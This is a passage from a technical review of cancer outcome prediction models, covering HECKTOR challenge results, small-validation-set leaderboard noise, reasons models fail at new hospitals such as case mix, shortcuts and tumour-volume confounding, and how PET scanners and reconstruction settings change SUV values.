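Most of the published scores pool all the test hospitals, but the organisers later reported the 2021 winner's scores by hospital. In *Automatic Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation and Outcome Prediction*, Andrearczyk, Oreiller and colleagues (2023) found a C-index of 0.727 in Poitiers, which had supplied 23 training patients, and 0.648 in Lausanne, which had supplied none. They think differences between the images are the more likely explanation, because the patients with unusual survival were in Poitiers, not Lausanne. The evidence for this is thin, since the two hospitals had only 40 events between them and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.08.

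The pooled score of 0.720 can be this close to the better hospital's 0.727 because the C-index also compares patients across hospitals. About half of all possible pairs in this test set had one patient from each hospital, and a rough calculation suggests that the model ranked about 75% of these mixed pairs correctly. Patients in Poitiers progressed more often and sooner, so a model could do better on the mixed pairs just by giving Poitiers patients higher risk scores. One team used the hospital's identity as a predictor. This doesn't help a doctor in Lausanne compare the risk of two patients there, so the 0.648 is more relevant to that doctor.

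In 2022, 200 of the 339 test patients came from MD Anderson, which had also supplied 197 of the 488 training patients. The winning score of 0.682 therefore reflects performance on new patients from a hospital in the training data at least as much as performance at new hospitals.

The order of the teams is also uncertain. When Andrearczyk and colleagues randomly resampled the 2021 test patients 1,000 times, BioMedIA came first in only half of the samples and as low as eighth in a few. Its lead over the next four teams was not statistically significant. Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions, and only the best one counted. The organisers repeatedly simulated 82 sets of random predictions, as many as the ranked teams had submitted, and the best set in each simulation scored 0.617 on average. The best random set almost never reached BioMedIA's 0.720, so BioMedIA's model did predict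 better than chance. But a winning score is the highest of many noisy scores, so a hospital that adopted the winning model should expect a somewhat lower one.

### A 2025 entry that fell almost to chance

*BRACHIO* reports, citing the organisers' overview, that a 2025 entry had a C-index of about 0.71 in cross-validation but 0.53 on the test hospitals. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop. If a fifth of the roughly 450 test patients had a recurrence, as in the training data, the 95% margin of error around 0.53 would be about ±0.07. With half as many recurrences, it would be about ±0.09, and 0.71 would still be far outside the range.

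The same entry's tumour outlines stayed about as accurate as before, so the software could still find the tumour on scans from the new hospitals. It failed at predicting outcomes from the images, a task for which the developers had far fewer labels. Small changes in brightness or texture could still have contributed, since they can alter a risk score without moving the edge of an outline much. It is also unclear from this case whether the cause was the scanners, the patients or a cross-validation score that was too high to begin with.

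In 2022, too, teams with better outlines did not tend to make better predictions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.065 among teams that entered both tasks. In 2021, teams could enter a separate contest in which their models received expert outlines of the primary tumour. The best score in that contest was 0.698, slightly below the 0.720 that BioMedIA reached without expert outlines. One possible reason is that the expert outlines left out the lymph nodes and the tissue around the tumour, which may also carry information about the outcome.

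Dexl and Ingrisch (2025), in *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Head and Neck Cancer*, report a milder problem from the same edition. Their network combined PET, CT, outlines and clinical data, and did well in cross-validation but less well on the competition's preliminary validation set. That set contains only about 50 patients, so any change in performance on it is hard to interpret, including a rise, as the BRACHIO team found a year later.

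### BRACHIO and the 50-patient validation set

BRACHIO starts from a network that its developers first trained on PET scans without outcome data. The network receives four flattened views of the scan, taken from different angles, and a final stage combines them with clinical variables to give a risk score. In cross-validation, the best of several versions kept the pre-trained network fixed and had a C-index of 0.688. Another version, in which the developers retrained the network's last layers along with the final stage, had a C-index of 0.646.

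They submitted the retrained version because it had the highest score on the public validation leaderboard, 0.889. It scored only 0.658 on the hidden test patients. The cross-validation average was a much better estimate, almost equal to the test score. Nobody knows whether the fixed version would have done better on the test patients.

The organisers did not disclose how many of the 50 validation patients relapsed. If 10 did, in line with the training data, the AUC depends on 10 × 40 = 400 pairs, each with one patient who relapsed and one who did not. Each relapsed patient is in 40 of these pairs, so moving one of them from the top of the model's risk ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 40 ÷ 400, or 0.10.

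The usual formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC takes this into account:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of patients with the event and n₀ is the number without it. Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) approximates the chance that two patients with the event both score higher than one without it. Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A) approximates the chance that one patient with the event scores higher than two without it. In this example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.224, 0.512 and 3.480, and add up to 4.216. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.103. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.103, or about 0.20, so a model with a true AUC of 0.66 could plausibly score anywhere from 0.46 to 0.86.

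Adding patients who don't relapse barely narrows the margin, which would still be 0.19 with 10 relapses and 400 relapse-free patients. The margin shrinks with more relapses, to about 0.07 in a test set of 400 patients with 80 relapses. The formula for the C-index with censored patients is more complicated, but having few events widens its margin too.

BRACHIO's 0.889 is slightly above this wide range, but there may have been fewer than 10 events. With five, the margin is 0.27 and a score of 0.889 would be unremarkable. Selection also plays a part, because HECKTOR's *submission instructions* for 2026 allow each team up to three entries in the validation phase. If three unrelated models all had a true AUC of 0.66 and were tested on 50 patients with 10 events, the best score would average about 0.75. Versions of one model resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but choosing the version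 with the highest leaderboard score still favours the luckiest one. The organisers also use this leaderboard to select the 15 teams that go on to the final test.

To avoid this problem, *HERMES* did not use the validation set to choose or adjust its model. It relied on cross-validation and weighted the parts of its model equally, on the grounds that about 700 patients were too few to estimate better weights.

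| C-index | BRACHIO | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, 727 patients | 0.646 | 0.715 |
| Validation leaderboard, about 50 patients | 0.889 | 0.679 |
| Hidden test, about 400 patients | 0.658 | – |

HERMES led by 0.07 in cross-validation but trailed by 0.21 on the leaderboard. Its paper came out before the test results, so the final comparison is missing. The 95% interval for its cross-validation score, 0.672 to 0.757, reflects uncertainty from the choice of patients but not from a change of hospital.

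The HERMES team also measured how much chance in training affects the results. Two loss functions compared on the same patients gave C-indexes of 0.713 and 0.693. When the team averaged three training runs with different random starting points, the C-indexes were 0.706 and 0.701, so the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.005.

BRACHIO's cross-validation score was close to its test score, but this may have been partly luck. The developers had split the patients at random instead of by hospital, so, as they acknowledge, cross-validation did not measure performance at new hospitals. They also submitted only the network from the best of the five rounds. That network had scored 0.710 in cross-validation, and its test score was 0.05 lower.

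### Do the scans add anything to clinical variables?

In BRACHIO's cross-validation, a Cox model with clinical variables alone scored 0.609. The submitted network scored 0.04 higher and the version with the fixed network 0.08 higher. The scans may not account for all of this gain, because the clinical model was linear, while both networks could combine their inputs in more complicated ways. When the team put its image features into a linear model too, images alone scored 0.628 and images with clinical variables 0.629. The gain from the scans was then only 0.02, about the same as the variation between rounds of cross-validation. However, the team's clinical variables include the volume of the primary tumour, which comes from the scan, so the comparison may understate what the images contribute.

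The 2021 edition allows a comparison of models using clinical data, images or both on hidden test patients. BioMedIA's clinical model scored 0.66 and its full model 0.720. The runner-up, Naser and colleagues, scored about 0.65 with images alone and 0.694 with clinical variables added. Another team's models that used images all performed close to chance, while one with only clinical variables reached 0.66. The best entries all combined images with clinical data, but models that used scans could easily do worse than those that didn't.

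Primary tumour volume by itself scored only 0.57 in 2021, although tumour volume did well in other studies. One possible reason is that the 2021 outlines covered only the primary tumour. The two-measurement model that did well in 2022 also counted the affected lymph nodes.

Missing data also weakened the clinical models. Oropharyngeal cancers caused by human papillomavirus (HPV) have a much better outlook than others, yet HPV status was missing for 36% of patients in 2022. A hospital that tests every patient would have a stronger clinical model, so the scan would add less. Software cannot yet replace the missing test results with predictions from the images. The best 2025 entry predicted HPV status with a balanced accuracy of 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

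### Selected patients and risk scores without a scale

The competition's scans are cleaner than those a hospital handles every day. The organisers convert the PET values to SUV and align the PET with the CT before participants receive the scans. In 2022 they excluded patients whose PET and CT did not line up, and the Zürich group left out tumours if metal artefacts, for example from dental fillings, spoiled more than half of their volume. In 2021 the organisers also supplied a box showing where the oropharynx was.

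The training data are also less varied than one would expect from the number of hospitals. In 2026, the download page listed 724 training patients with outcomes, of whom 424 (59%) came from MD Anderson and 11 from Zürich. A model can therefore do well in pooled cross-validation mainly by fitting MD Anderson's patients.

The ranking depends only on the order of the risk scores. Teams may submit numbers on any scale, so the organisers cannot check calibration. The HERMES paper also lists unchecked calibration among its own limitations. The C-index does not show how many patients a doctor would treat differently, or whether they would benefit. After the 2022 edition, Andrearczyk and colleagues judged that the predictions were better than random but could not yet guide the choice of treatment, and the best score in 2025 was no higher than in 2022.

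## Why does a model that works at one hospital fail at another?

The 2025 HECKTOR entry whose C-index fell from 0.71 to 0.53 could have failed for any of four reasons. Its original score may have been too high. The patients at the test hospitals may have differed from the development patients, or the scanners may have produced different images. Patients with similar scans may also have had different outcomes at the test hospitals, for instance because those hospitals treated the disease differently. These causes often occur together, but they call for different responses. A drop caused by different patients may require no change to the model, while better image correction may fix a drop caused by a new scanner.

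Let x be everything the model receives about a patient (the scan and any clinical variables) and y the outcome. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is at a hospital. A trained model estimates P(y given x), the chance of the outcome among patients with a particular input.

| Cause | What differs at the new hospital | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original score too high | Possibly nothing | The score is already lower on unused patients from the development hospitals |
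| Different patients (case mix) | P(x) | The score is as high as a correct model could get on these patients |
| Different images (acquisition shift) | P(x), and usually P(y given x) | Two scans or reconstructions of the same patient get different risk scores |
| Different link between image and outcome | P(y given x) | Patients with the same input have a different event rate, and the images are comparable |

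### The original score was too high

With few events and many parameters, a network can fit chance patterns. Training *BRACHIO* involved adjusting about 3.65 million weights using 148 events, or roughly 25,000 weights per event. In a sample of radiomics studies that Pozzi and colleagues describe, the median was 7.5 events per parameter. This comparison overstates the difference, because most of BRACHIO's weights started from a pre-trained network, and randomly switching off parts of the final stage during training limited overfitting. Even so, 148 events can determine very little about so many weights. Choosing the best of several versions, as on the HECKTOR leaderboard, inflates the score further, and more so with each version a team tries.

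Leakage occurs when information about the test patients is used in training. A researcher might start with 2,000 image features, use all 100 patients to pick the 20 that best match the outcomes, and only then begin cross-validation. The test patients' outcomes have influenced the choice, so features that match by chance look useful. Pozzi and colleagues report that this mistake raised the AUC by up to 0.15 across ten public radiomics datasets. Harmonising the data from all the hospitals before setting test patients aside also leaks information. Datasets that look independent may also share patients.

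A team can detect most of these errors without going to a new hospital by setting aside some patients from the development hospitals and using them only to test the finished model. If the model scores lower on these patients than it did during development, the earlier score was too high, as happened with the lesion-only lymphoma network. This check misses errors that also affect the results on the held-out patients, such as a network's reliance on some feature of the hospital itself.

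### The patients are different

Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups with relapse risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, and all three are exactly right. Hospital A has 100 patients in each group, so 100 patients relapse (10 + 30 + 60) and 200 do not. Pairing each patient who relapsed with each who did not gives 20,000 pairs. The model ranks the 60 relapsed patients in the top group above the 160 relapse-free patients in the lower two, which makes 9,600 correct pairs. It ranks the 30 in the middle group above the 90 relapse-free patients in the bottom group, which adds 2,700. Another 5,400 pairs are ties because both patients are in the same group, and each tie counts as half a correct pair.

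AUC = (12,300 + 2,700) ÷ 20,000 = 0.75

Hospital B uses the same model but has 20, 260 and 20 patients in the three groups. There, 92 patients relapse and 208 do not, which gives 19,136 pairs. The model ranks 3,804 pairs correctly and ties 14,328.

AUC = (3,804 + 7,164) ÷ 19,136 = 0.57

Every predicted risk is still correct. The AUC is lower because in three-quarters of the patient pairs at hospital B, both patients have the same predicted risk. Retraining the model on the same information would not help. The lower AUC still matters to hospital B because the model is no better than chance at telling most of its patients apart.

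In this example only P(x) changed. Real differences between patients often change P(y given x) as well, because the model doesn't receive everything that affects the outcome. A head and neck cancer model might not be given HPV status, for example. If hospital B treats more people with HPV-related cancer, its patients will relapse less often than patients with similar scans at hospital A. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (TRIPOD-Cluster) notes more generally that event rates depend partly on characteristics the model leaves out.

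### Separating case mix from model error

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) propose measuring how much the new patients differ from the development patients before interpreting the model's performance. They fit a second model, the membership model, which uses the predictors and the outcome to classify each patient as belonging to the development data or the new data. If the membership model's AUC is near 0.5, the two groups are nearly alike. The study then tests whether the original model's results can be reproduced in similar patients, but provides little evidence about whether it works in different ones.

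They also compare the spread of predicted risks, measured as the standard deviation of the log-odds. A wider spread makes patients easier to rank. In the example above, the standard deviation falls from 1.06 at hospital A to 0.48 at hospital B.

To demonstrate the method, the team used data from 1,295 primary-care patients to develop a model that detects blood clots in the leg veins, then tested it on three other groups of patients.

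| Group | Membership AUC | Model's AUC | Actual odds of a clot compared with predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | – | 0.79 | equal |
| 1 (primary care) | 0.56 | 0.76 | about 40% lower |
| 2 (primary care) | 0.71 | 0.82 | about 5% lower |
| 3 (hospital care) | 0.68 | 0.85 | about 90% higher |

The patients in group 1 closely resembled the development patients, but the model's predicted risks were clearly too high. Some factor the predictors didn't capture must have made clots less common there. In group 3, the AUC rose because the patients were more varied, but the predicted risks were much too low. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the model worked best in group 3, where its predicted risks were least accurate.

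Debray and colleagues then check whether predictions are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. This pattern usually indicates overfitting, though it can also occur when the predictors have weaker effects in the new group.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) uses a benchmark to measure how much of a drop in AUC is due to case mix. The researcher generates an artificial outcome for each new patient from their predicted risk, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the event in about 30 of 100 repetitions. The AUC calculated with these artificial outcomes is the one the model would have if all its predicted risks were correct. For hospital B above, it would be 0.57, the same as the observed AUC, so none of the drop would be due to model error.

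In one simulation, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The benchmark, which is the AUC expected if the model were correct for the new patients, fell almost as far, so case mix explained the drop. In another simulation, the patients were more varied, which raised the benchmark to 0.96, but the predictor had a weaker effect, so the AUC stayed at 0.92. The AUC alone would not have revealed that the model overestimated the predictor's effect in these patients.

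A model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its development data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Each study's AUC can be compared with a benchmark, the AUC expected for that study's patients if the model's predictions were correct. In one study the AUC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the loss was almost entirely due to case mix. In another the AUC was 0.69 and the benchmark was 0.77, so the predictions were less accurate for those patients. Although the two AUCs are nearly identical, only the second result would be a reason to change the model.

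These methods need some adaptation for imaging. The benchmark requires predicted probabilities, but many networks output only a risk score. Debray and colleagues also caution that the spread of scores is less informative for survival data, because it ignores the underlying event rate over time. A membership model given the scans could probably detect which scanner was used, which would confuse differences between patients with differences between images. Giving it only clinical variables, such as age, stage and treatment, is safer.

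### The images are different

Suppose a new scanner measures every tumour's SUV as 20% lower than the old one did, so a tumour that measured 10 now measures 8. P(x) shifts lower. P(y given x) changes too, because a reading of 8 now comes from a tumour that used to measure 10. A model that relies on SUV will underestimate the risk, but it will still rank the hospital's patients in the same order because all the readings shift together. The ranking becomes less accurate if the hospital uses both scanners, or if the model relies on noise and fine texture, which vary less predictably between scanners.

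Most datasets differ from one another in both their images and their patients. *Predicting lung cancer survival with attention-based CT slices combination* uses a public dataset of 422 people with stage I to III disease, scanned on several models from one Siemens scanner family. Its private dataset has 119 people, all with stage III disease and treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy together. They were scanned on a different Siemens model with fixed settings. If a network does worse on one of these datasets, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the scanner, the stage or the treatment is responsible.

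The most convincing way to test whether reconstruction affects a model is to reconstruct one scan in two ways and compare the risk scores. The disease is the same in both images, so it can't explain a difference. Comparing groups of patients from different scanners is weaker evidence, because the patients may differ too. *Optimizing surgical decision-making for lung adenocarcinoma by preoperatively identifying pathological high-risk factors* describes a CT network that flagged 43% of patients scanned on Siemens machines, 36% on Philips and 36% on GE. The shares who truly had high-risk features were similar, at 44%, 33% and 34%. This is reassuring about the overall rate, but it doesn't show that the network flagged the right patients on each scanner.

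Testing several models on the same external patients can rule out one explanation for a model's failure. In *Empirical investigation of 3D CT Foundation Models and Unsupervised Adaptation*, Guetarni, Windal and colleagues (2026) predicted recurrence of head and neck cancer within two years using features from four networks that other groups had pre-trained on large collections of CT scans. They trained their predictors on one public dataset and tested them on held-out patients from that dataset and on a second dataset.

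| Pre-trained network | Other input | AUC, same dataset | AUC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA3D | none | 0.668 | 0.545 |
| CT-FM | clinical data | 0.643 | 0.539 |
| CT-CLIP | clinical data | 0.625 | 0.641 |

Some of the loss probably came from image features that don't carry over between datasets, because the CT-CLIP predictor did not lose accuracy. If the patients in the second dataset had just been harder to rank, all three predictors should have done worse. The second dataset had at most about 60 recurrences, so each external figure has a margin of error of at least 0.08. The comparison also can't show whether the features failed because of the scanners or because of another difference between the datasets.

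### The same image goes with a different outcome

Treatment can change the outcome without changing the scan taken before it. If one hospital adds chemotherapy to radiotherapy for large tumours and another doesn't, patients with identical scans will have different relapse rates. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PREDICT, a breast cancer model whose predicted risks were inaccurate for young women with no cancer in their lymph nodes who had not received systemic treatment, such as chemotherapy.

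Differences in follow-up and outcome definitions also matter. A hospital that scans its patients every three months will find some relapses earlier than one that waits for symptoms, so it will record more relapses within two years. If one hospital counts deaths from any cause as events and another counts only relapses, they are measuring different outcomes.

When such a difference raises or lowers everyone's risk by a similar factor, the model still ranks patients about as well as before, but its predicted risks are wrong. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports this pattern for a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The AUC was 0.708 in development and 0.718 in 100 patients from another hospital, but the predicted risks were far too high. A predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 26%, though the exact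 size of the error is uncertain because there were only 25 events. Recalibration can fix an error like this without retraining the model.

A difference that affects some patients more than others is harder to fix. If extra chemotherapy helps mainly people with large tumours, tumour size becomes a weaker predictor and the ranking of patients changes. Nieboer and colleagues test for this by refitting the model's predictors to the new patients. In the brain injury study, refitting raised the model's score from 0.69 to 0.73, so the same predictors performed better with different weights. Refitting a whole network would take far more events than most hospitals have, but a team could refit a small survival model to the network's final features.

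A change in how images relate to outcomes can look exactly like an unrecorded difference between the patients at the two hospitals. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the two groups on case mix, measurement, treatment, outcome definitions and missing data, and checking the model's performance in subgroups. This requires the new hospital to record treatment and follow-up in some detail.

### Shortcuts and hospital signatures

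A shortcut is a cue that predicts the outcome in the development data but doesn't reflect the disease process the model is supposed to capture. The model fails when the cue disappears or its connection with the outcome changes. Shortcuts combine two of the causes above, because they inflate the original score and P(y given x) then changes at the new hospital.

A model can appear to predict outcomes by recognising which hospital made the scan. Suppose two hospitals supply 100 patients each, and 40 relapse at the first and 10 at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives everyone at the first a higher score, reaches an AUC of 0.70 on the pooled patients. Its AUC within either hospital is 0.50, and it is useless at a third. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital exposes the problem.

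In the best-known example, from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two training systems, and a network could identify which of them an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. When the team resampled the patients so that pneumonia was ten times as common in one training system as in the other, the AUC rose on new patients from those two systems but not at the third.

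Frederick Howard and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 in pathology slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples from many hospitals. Neural networks could identify the hospital that had submitted a slide, even after standard colour correction. Survival, tumour stage and mutations varied between hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped to predict them. Models looked more accurate when the same hospitals supplied the training and test slides.

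Such a signature gives a model a possible shortcut, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against assuming that the model uses it. The review cites an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from a pathology network's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease predictions had depended very little on the hospital signature.

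Treatment can also leave a visible cue. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network with an AUC of 0.940 for collapsed lungs on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without, which come from the patients who may still need a diagnosis. Networks can also use cues that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which Alzheimer's classifiers used traces of a patient's sex and race in MRI scans.

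Recent evidence from CT is less clear-cut. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2026) tested networks that estimate lung cancer risk on scans before and after a quality-control step that focuses the scans on the lungs. The AUC of one network, Sybil, fell from 0.886 to 0.837 after this step. The team attributes the drop to Sybil's reliance on context or shortcuts outside the lungs. However, Sybil's developers trained it on full scans, so it may have done worse because the processed scans differed from its training data.

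Some cues outside the tumour are medically reasonable. The lung cancer survival network in *Unsupervised risk factor identification across cancer types and data modalities* sometimes based its risk score partly on the heart, both in its original data and at another hospital. Heart disease does shorten the lives of people with lung cancer. For the CT network that flagged similar shares of patients on different scanners, smokers made up 28% of the high-risk group and 14% of the low-risk group. The network received no information about smoking, but smoking may well be connected with the tumour features it was trained to find. Cues like these can carry over to a new hospital, though they may add nothing to what a doctor could learn by asking the patient.

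A 2026 University of Warwick study of networks that predict mutations and other biomarkers from pathology slides shows how hard it is to prove that a model uses shortcuts. According to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*, a network might detect a BRAF mutation through another trait that often accompanies it, and accuracy fell substantially within subgroups that shared such a trait. This drop fits the shortcut explanation, but a narrower case mix can also lower a score. In the worked example, the AUC within any one risk group is 0.50 even though the model is correct. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Warns AI Often Predicts Gene Mutations by Looking at Unrelated Traits* (2026) reports that the networks were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone. This comparison is stronger evidence than the subgroup results that the networks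 add little.

### Models that mostly measure tumour volume

In 2014 Hugo Aerts and colleagues published a radiomics signature of four CT features that predicted survival in lung and head and neck cancer. It became one of the most cited results in the field. Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, rebuilt the signature in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019) and obtained a C-index of 0.64 in external validation. They then shuffled the voxels at random, which destroyed the texture but kept the tumour outlines. The C-index for head and neck cancer was still 0.64, the same as for tumour volume alone.

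Three of the four features rose and fell with tumour volume, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.99 according to *Vulnerabilities of radiomics*, a commentary on the study. One of the strongest correlations was for grey-level non-uniformity, which is supposed to describe texture. To calculate it, software finds runs of neighbouring voxels with the same brightness and counts the runs at each brightness level. It then squares these counts, adds the squares and divides the sum by the total number of runs. If a tumour has twice the volume but the same texture, every count doubles. The sum of squares therefore quadruples while the total number of runs doubles, so the feature doubles.

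A model that relies largely on tumour volume can do well at new hospitals, because larger tumours have a worse outlook in many cancers. Changes in image noise or brightness usually affect volume less than texture, provided the hospitals outline tumours in the same way. But doctors can already get the volume from an outline, and the cancer's stage often reflects tumour size. External validation can therefore confirm that the model predicts survival without showing that its other image features improve the prediction.

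The problem extends beyond this signature. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects*, nearly 30% of radiomics features correlated strongly with tumour volume, and the features independent of volume could not separate patients by risk. The PET study *Multicollinearity and redundancy of the PET radiomic feature set* (2025) found that at least two-thirds of the features could be left out because they duplicated others, and the same pattern appeared in five groups of patients with different tumours.

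Images may still hold some information beyond tumour size. According to *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes*, the kidney cancer study *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* excluded 473 of 1,160 CT features because tumour size affected them. The kidney cancer study also corrected for slice thickness. Its remaining signature still divided patients into two groups with different survival, although all the data came from one public collection.

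Deep networks need the same check, especially those that receive a tumour outline, because they can learn the tumour's volume from the outline alone. Developers can compare the network with volume on the same external patients, or test how well the network ranks patients with similarly sized tumours. They can also retrain the network on shuffled images and see whether its score falls. The software described in BHKLab's *Usage Guide* produces shuffled versions of CT scans for radiomics, so this control takes little extra work.

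## How do scanners and reconstruction change a PET image?

Reconstruction settings alone can change a tumour's highest SUV by 20%, and by about 50% on the newest scanners. They can also raise or lower the measured tumour volume, depending on how the hospital outlines the tumour. Dose, timing and scanner hardware cause further differences.

Scanning practice varies among the ten HECKTOR hospitals. *A Multimodal and Multi-centric Head and Neck Cancer Dataset for Tumor Segmentation* (Saeed, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings at nine of them. Doses are in millions of becquerels (MBq) and are medians unless marked.

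| Hospital | Dose (MBq) | Minutes from injection to scan | Seconds per bed position | Slice thickness (mm) | Pixel width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish General, Montreal | 584 | 90 | 300 | 3.27 | 3.52 |
| Maisonneuve-Rosemont, Montreal | 475 | 90 | 360 | 3.27 | 3.52 |
| Poitiers | 421 (mean) | 60 | 150 | 5 | 4 |
| MD Anderson, Houston | 401 | 90 | 180 | 3.27 | 5.46 |
| Sherbrooke | 325 | 90 | 150 | 4 | 4 |
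| University of Montreal | 315 | 90 | 300 | 4 | 4 |
| Nantes | 204 | 60 | varies | 2 | 4 |
| Henri Becquerel, Rouen | about 3 per kg | 90 | varies | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| Zürich | 178–513 (range) | about 60 | varies | varies | varies |

A typical voxel at MD Anderson is 97 mm³, four times the volume of one in Rouen. Since MD Anderson supplied 59% of the 2026 training patients, most of the training scans have large voxels and were taken 90 minutes after injection.

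### Dose, weight, glucose and waiting time

The first errors arise before the scan starts. SUV depends on the recorded dose and body weight, so a mistake in either changes every value in the scan by the same factor. If staff enter 77 kg for a 70 kg patient, all the values are 10% too high. If 5% of the dose stays in the syringe and nobody subtracts it, the values are about 5% too low. A ten-minute mismatch between the injection room and scanner clocks adds an error of about 6% through the decay correction.

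SUVs can be hard to compare between patients even when the recorded weights are correct. Fat takes up little FDG, so healthy tissue in heavier patients tends to have higher SUVs. Some hospitals use lean body mass instead of total weight in the calculation, which gives lower values for the same image.

Routine checks catch only large mistakes. Ferrández, Golla and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of an AI method for [18F]FDG PET/CT outcome prediction*, accepted a scan if the liver's average SUV was between 1.3 and 3.0 and the activity in the image was 50–80% of the injected dose. If a patient's true liver SUV were 2.0 and their weight were entered 40% too high, the scan could still pass both checks, because the liver would measure 2.8 and the second check does not use weight.

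High blood glucose reduces the tumour's uptake of FDG, because glucose competes with FDG for entry into cells. The team's limit of 11 mmol/L excludes the extreme cases but does not correct the SUV of a patient at 10 mmol/L.

Waiting time has a similar effect. Most tumours continue to accumulate FDG after the first hour while the level in the blood falls, so a tumour usually has a higher SUV at 90 minutes than at 60. Decay correction cannot remove this difference, because the tumour contains a larger share of the tracer. In the HECKTOR data, the 60-minute scans come from Poitiers, Nantes and Zürich, so waiting time is confounded with everything else that distinguishes those hospitals.

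### Scan time, detectors and noise

A PET scanner counts pairs of gamma rays that leave the body in opposite directions. Because the decays that produce them are random, the relative noise falls with the square root of the count, so four times as many pairs halve the noise. Most scanners cover the body in steps, and the count depends on the dose and on how long the bed stays at each position. Patients at the Jewish General receive a larger dose than those in Sherbrooke and spend twice as long at each position, so their bodies produce about 3.6 times as many decays per position. If the scanners and patients were otherwise alike, the data from Sherbrooke would be about 1.9 times as noisy.

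Noise raises SUVmax, the value of the brightest voxel in the tumour, because that voxel is often one where the random error is positive. Pyka, Weissenrieder and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion conspicuity by size in [18F]FDG long-axial field-of-view PET/CT*, measured this effect in 160 tumours from 57 patients. They used a long-axial scanner, a new type whose detectors surround about a metre of the body and catch far more gamma rays. They reconstructed each scan twice, once from all its data and once from a smaller part that imitated a conventional scan.

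The average liver SUV barely changed, but its voxel-to-voxel variation was 0.34 in the imitation and 0.18 in the full version. SUVmax was 5–9% higher in the noisier images, while SUVpeak, the average over a small region around the hottest part of the tumour, stayed almost the same. A network that relies on isolated bright voxels could give different predictions for the two versions even though their average uptake is nearly the same.

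Newer digital scanners, which use silicon light sensors in place of photomultiplier tubes, can also raise SUVmax. The phantom study *Assessing small-lesion detectability and acquisition time optimisation in silicon-detector-Based PET* used fluid-filled spheres 4 to 13 mm wide. The silicon-based scanner detected smaller and fainter spheres in less time.

*Comparison of digital and analog [68Ga]Ga-PSMA-11 PET/CT for detecting post-prostatectomy biochemical recurrence* compared 97 lesions in men who had both kinds of scan. The median lesion SUVmax was higher on the digital scanner than on the analog one (14.3 against 10.3), but the average liver SUV was lower (3.7 against 4.1). No single scaling factor could correct both differences, and dividing the tumour's SUV by the liver's would widen the gap between scanners. The scans used a prostate cancer tracer rather than FDG, so the exact figures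 may not apply to the models discussed here.

Many newer scanners also use time-of-flight. If one gamma ray of a pair arrives before the other, the decay took place nearer the first detector. The digital scanner in *Improving Generalizability of PET DL Algorithms* measures the difference to within about 380 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), which locates the decay to within about 6 cm along the line between the detectors. At 230 picoseconds, which some long-axial scanners achieve, the uncertainty is about 3.5 cm. That is much wider than a small tumour, but the timing information reduces the noise that spreads along each line during reconstruction.

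In practice, many of these settings change together. The hospital in *Evaluation of Bone Invasion in Gingival Squamous Cell Carcinoma Using PET/CT Radiomics* replaced its scanner in July 2024. It also cut the dose per kilogram by almost half, reduced the time per bed position from 2.5 to 1.5 minutes, went from 2 rounds of reconstruction to 25, and tripled the number of pixels across the image. A model that had worked there in June would have received quite different images in July, even for similar patients.

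### How reconstruction changes SUV and volume

The standard reconstruction method starts with a guess at the image and calculates what the scanner would have measured if the guess were right. It compares this with the real data, corrects the guess and repeats. To save time, each correction usually uses only a subset of the data, so two iterations with 20 subsets make 40 corrections. The large structures appear early, while later corrections bring out small hot spots but also amplify noise, so hospitals stop after a chosen number.

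Point-spread-function modelling adds a description of the scanner's own blur to this calculation. The software can then partly reverse the blur, which makes small tumours brighter and sharper. *Impact of time of flight and point spread function on quantitative parameters* reconstructed the same lung tumours four ways, with these averages:

| Reconstruction | SUVmax | SUVmean | Tumour volume (cm³) |
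|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.28 | 4.36 | 2.94 |
| With time-of-flight | 7.50 | 4.51 | 2.85 |
| With point-spread-function modelling | 8.34 | 5.01 | 2.48 |
| With both | 8.87 | 5.36 | 2.31 |

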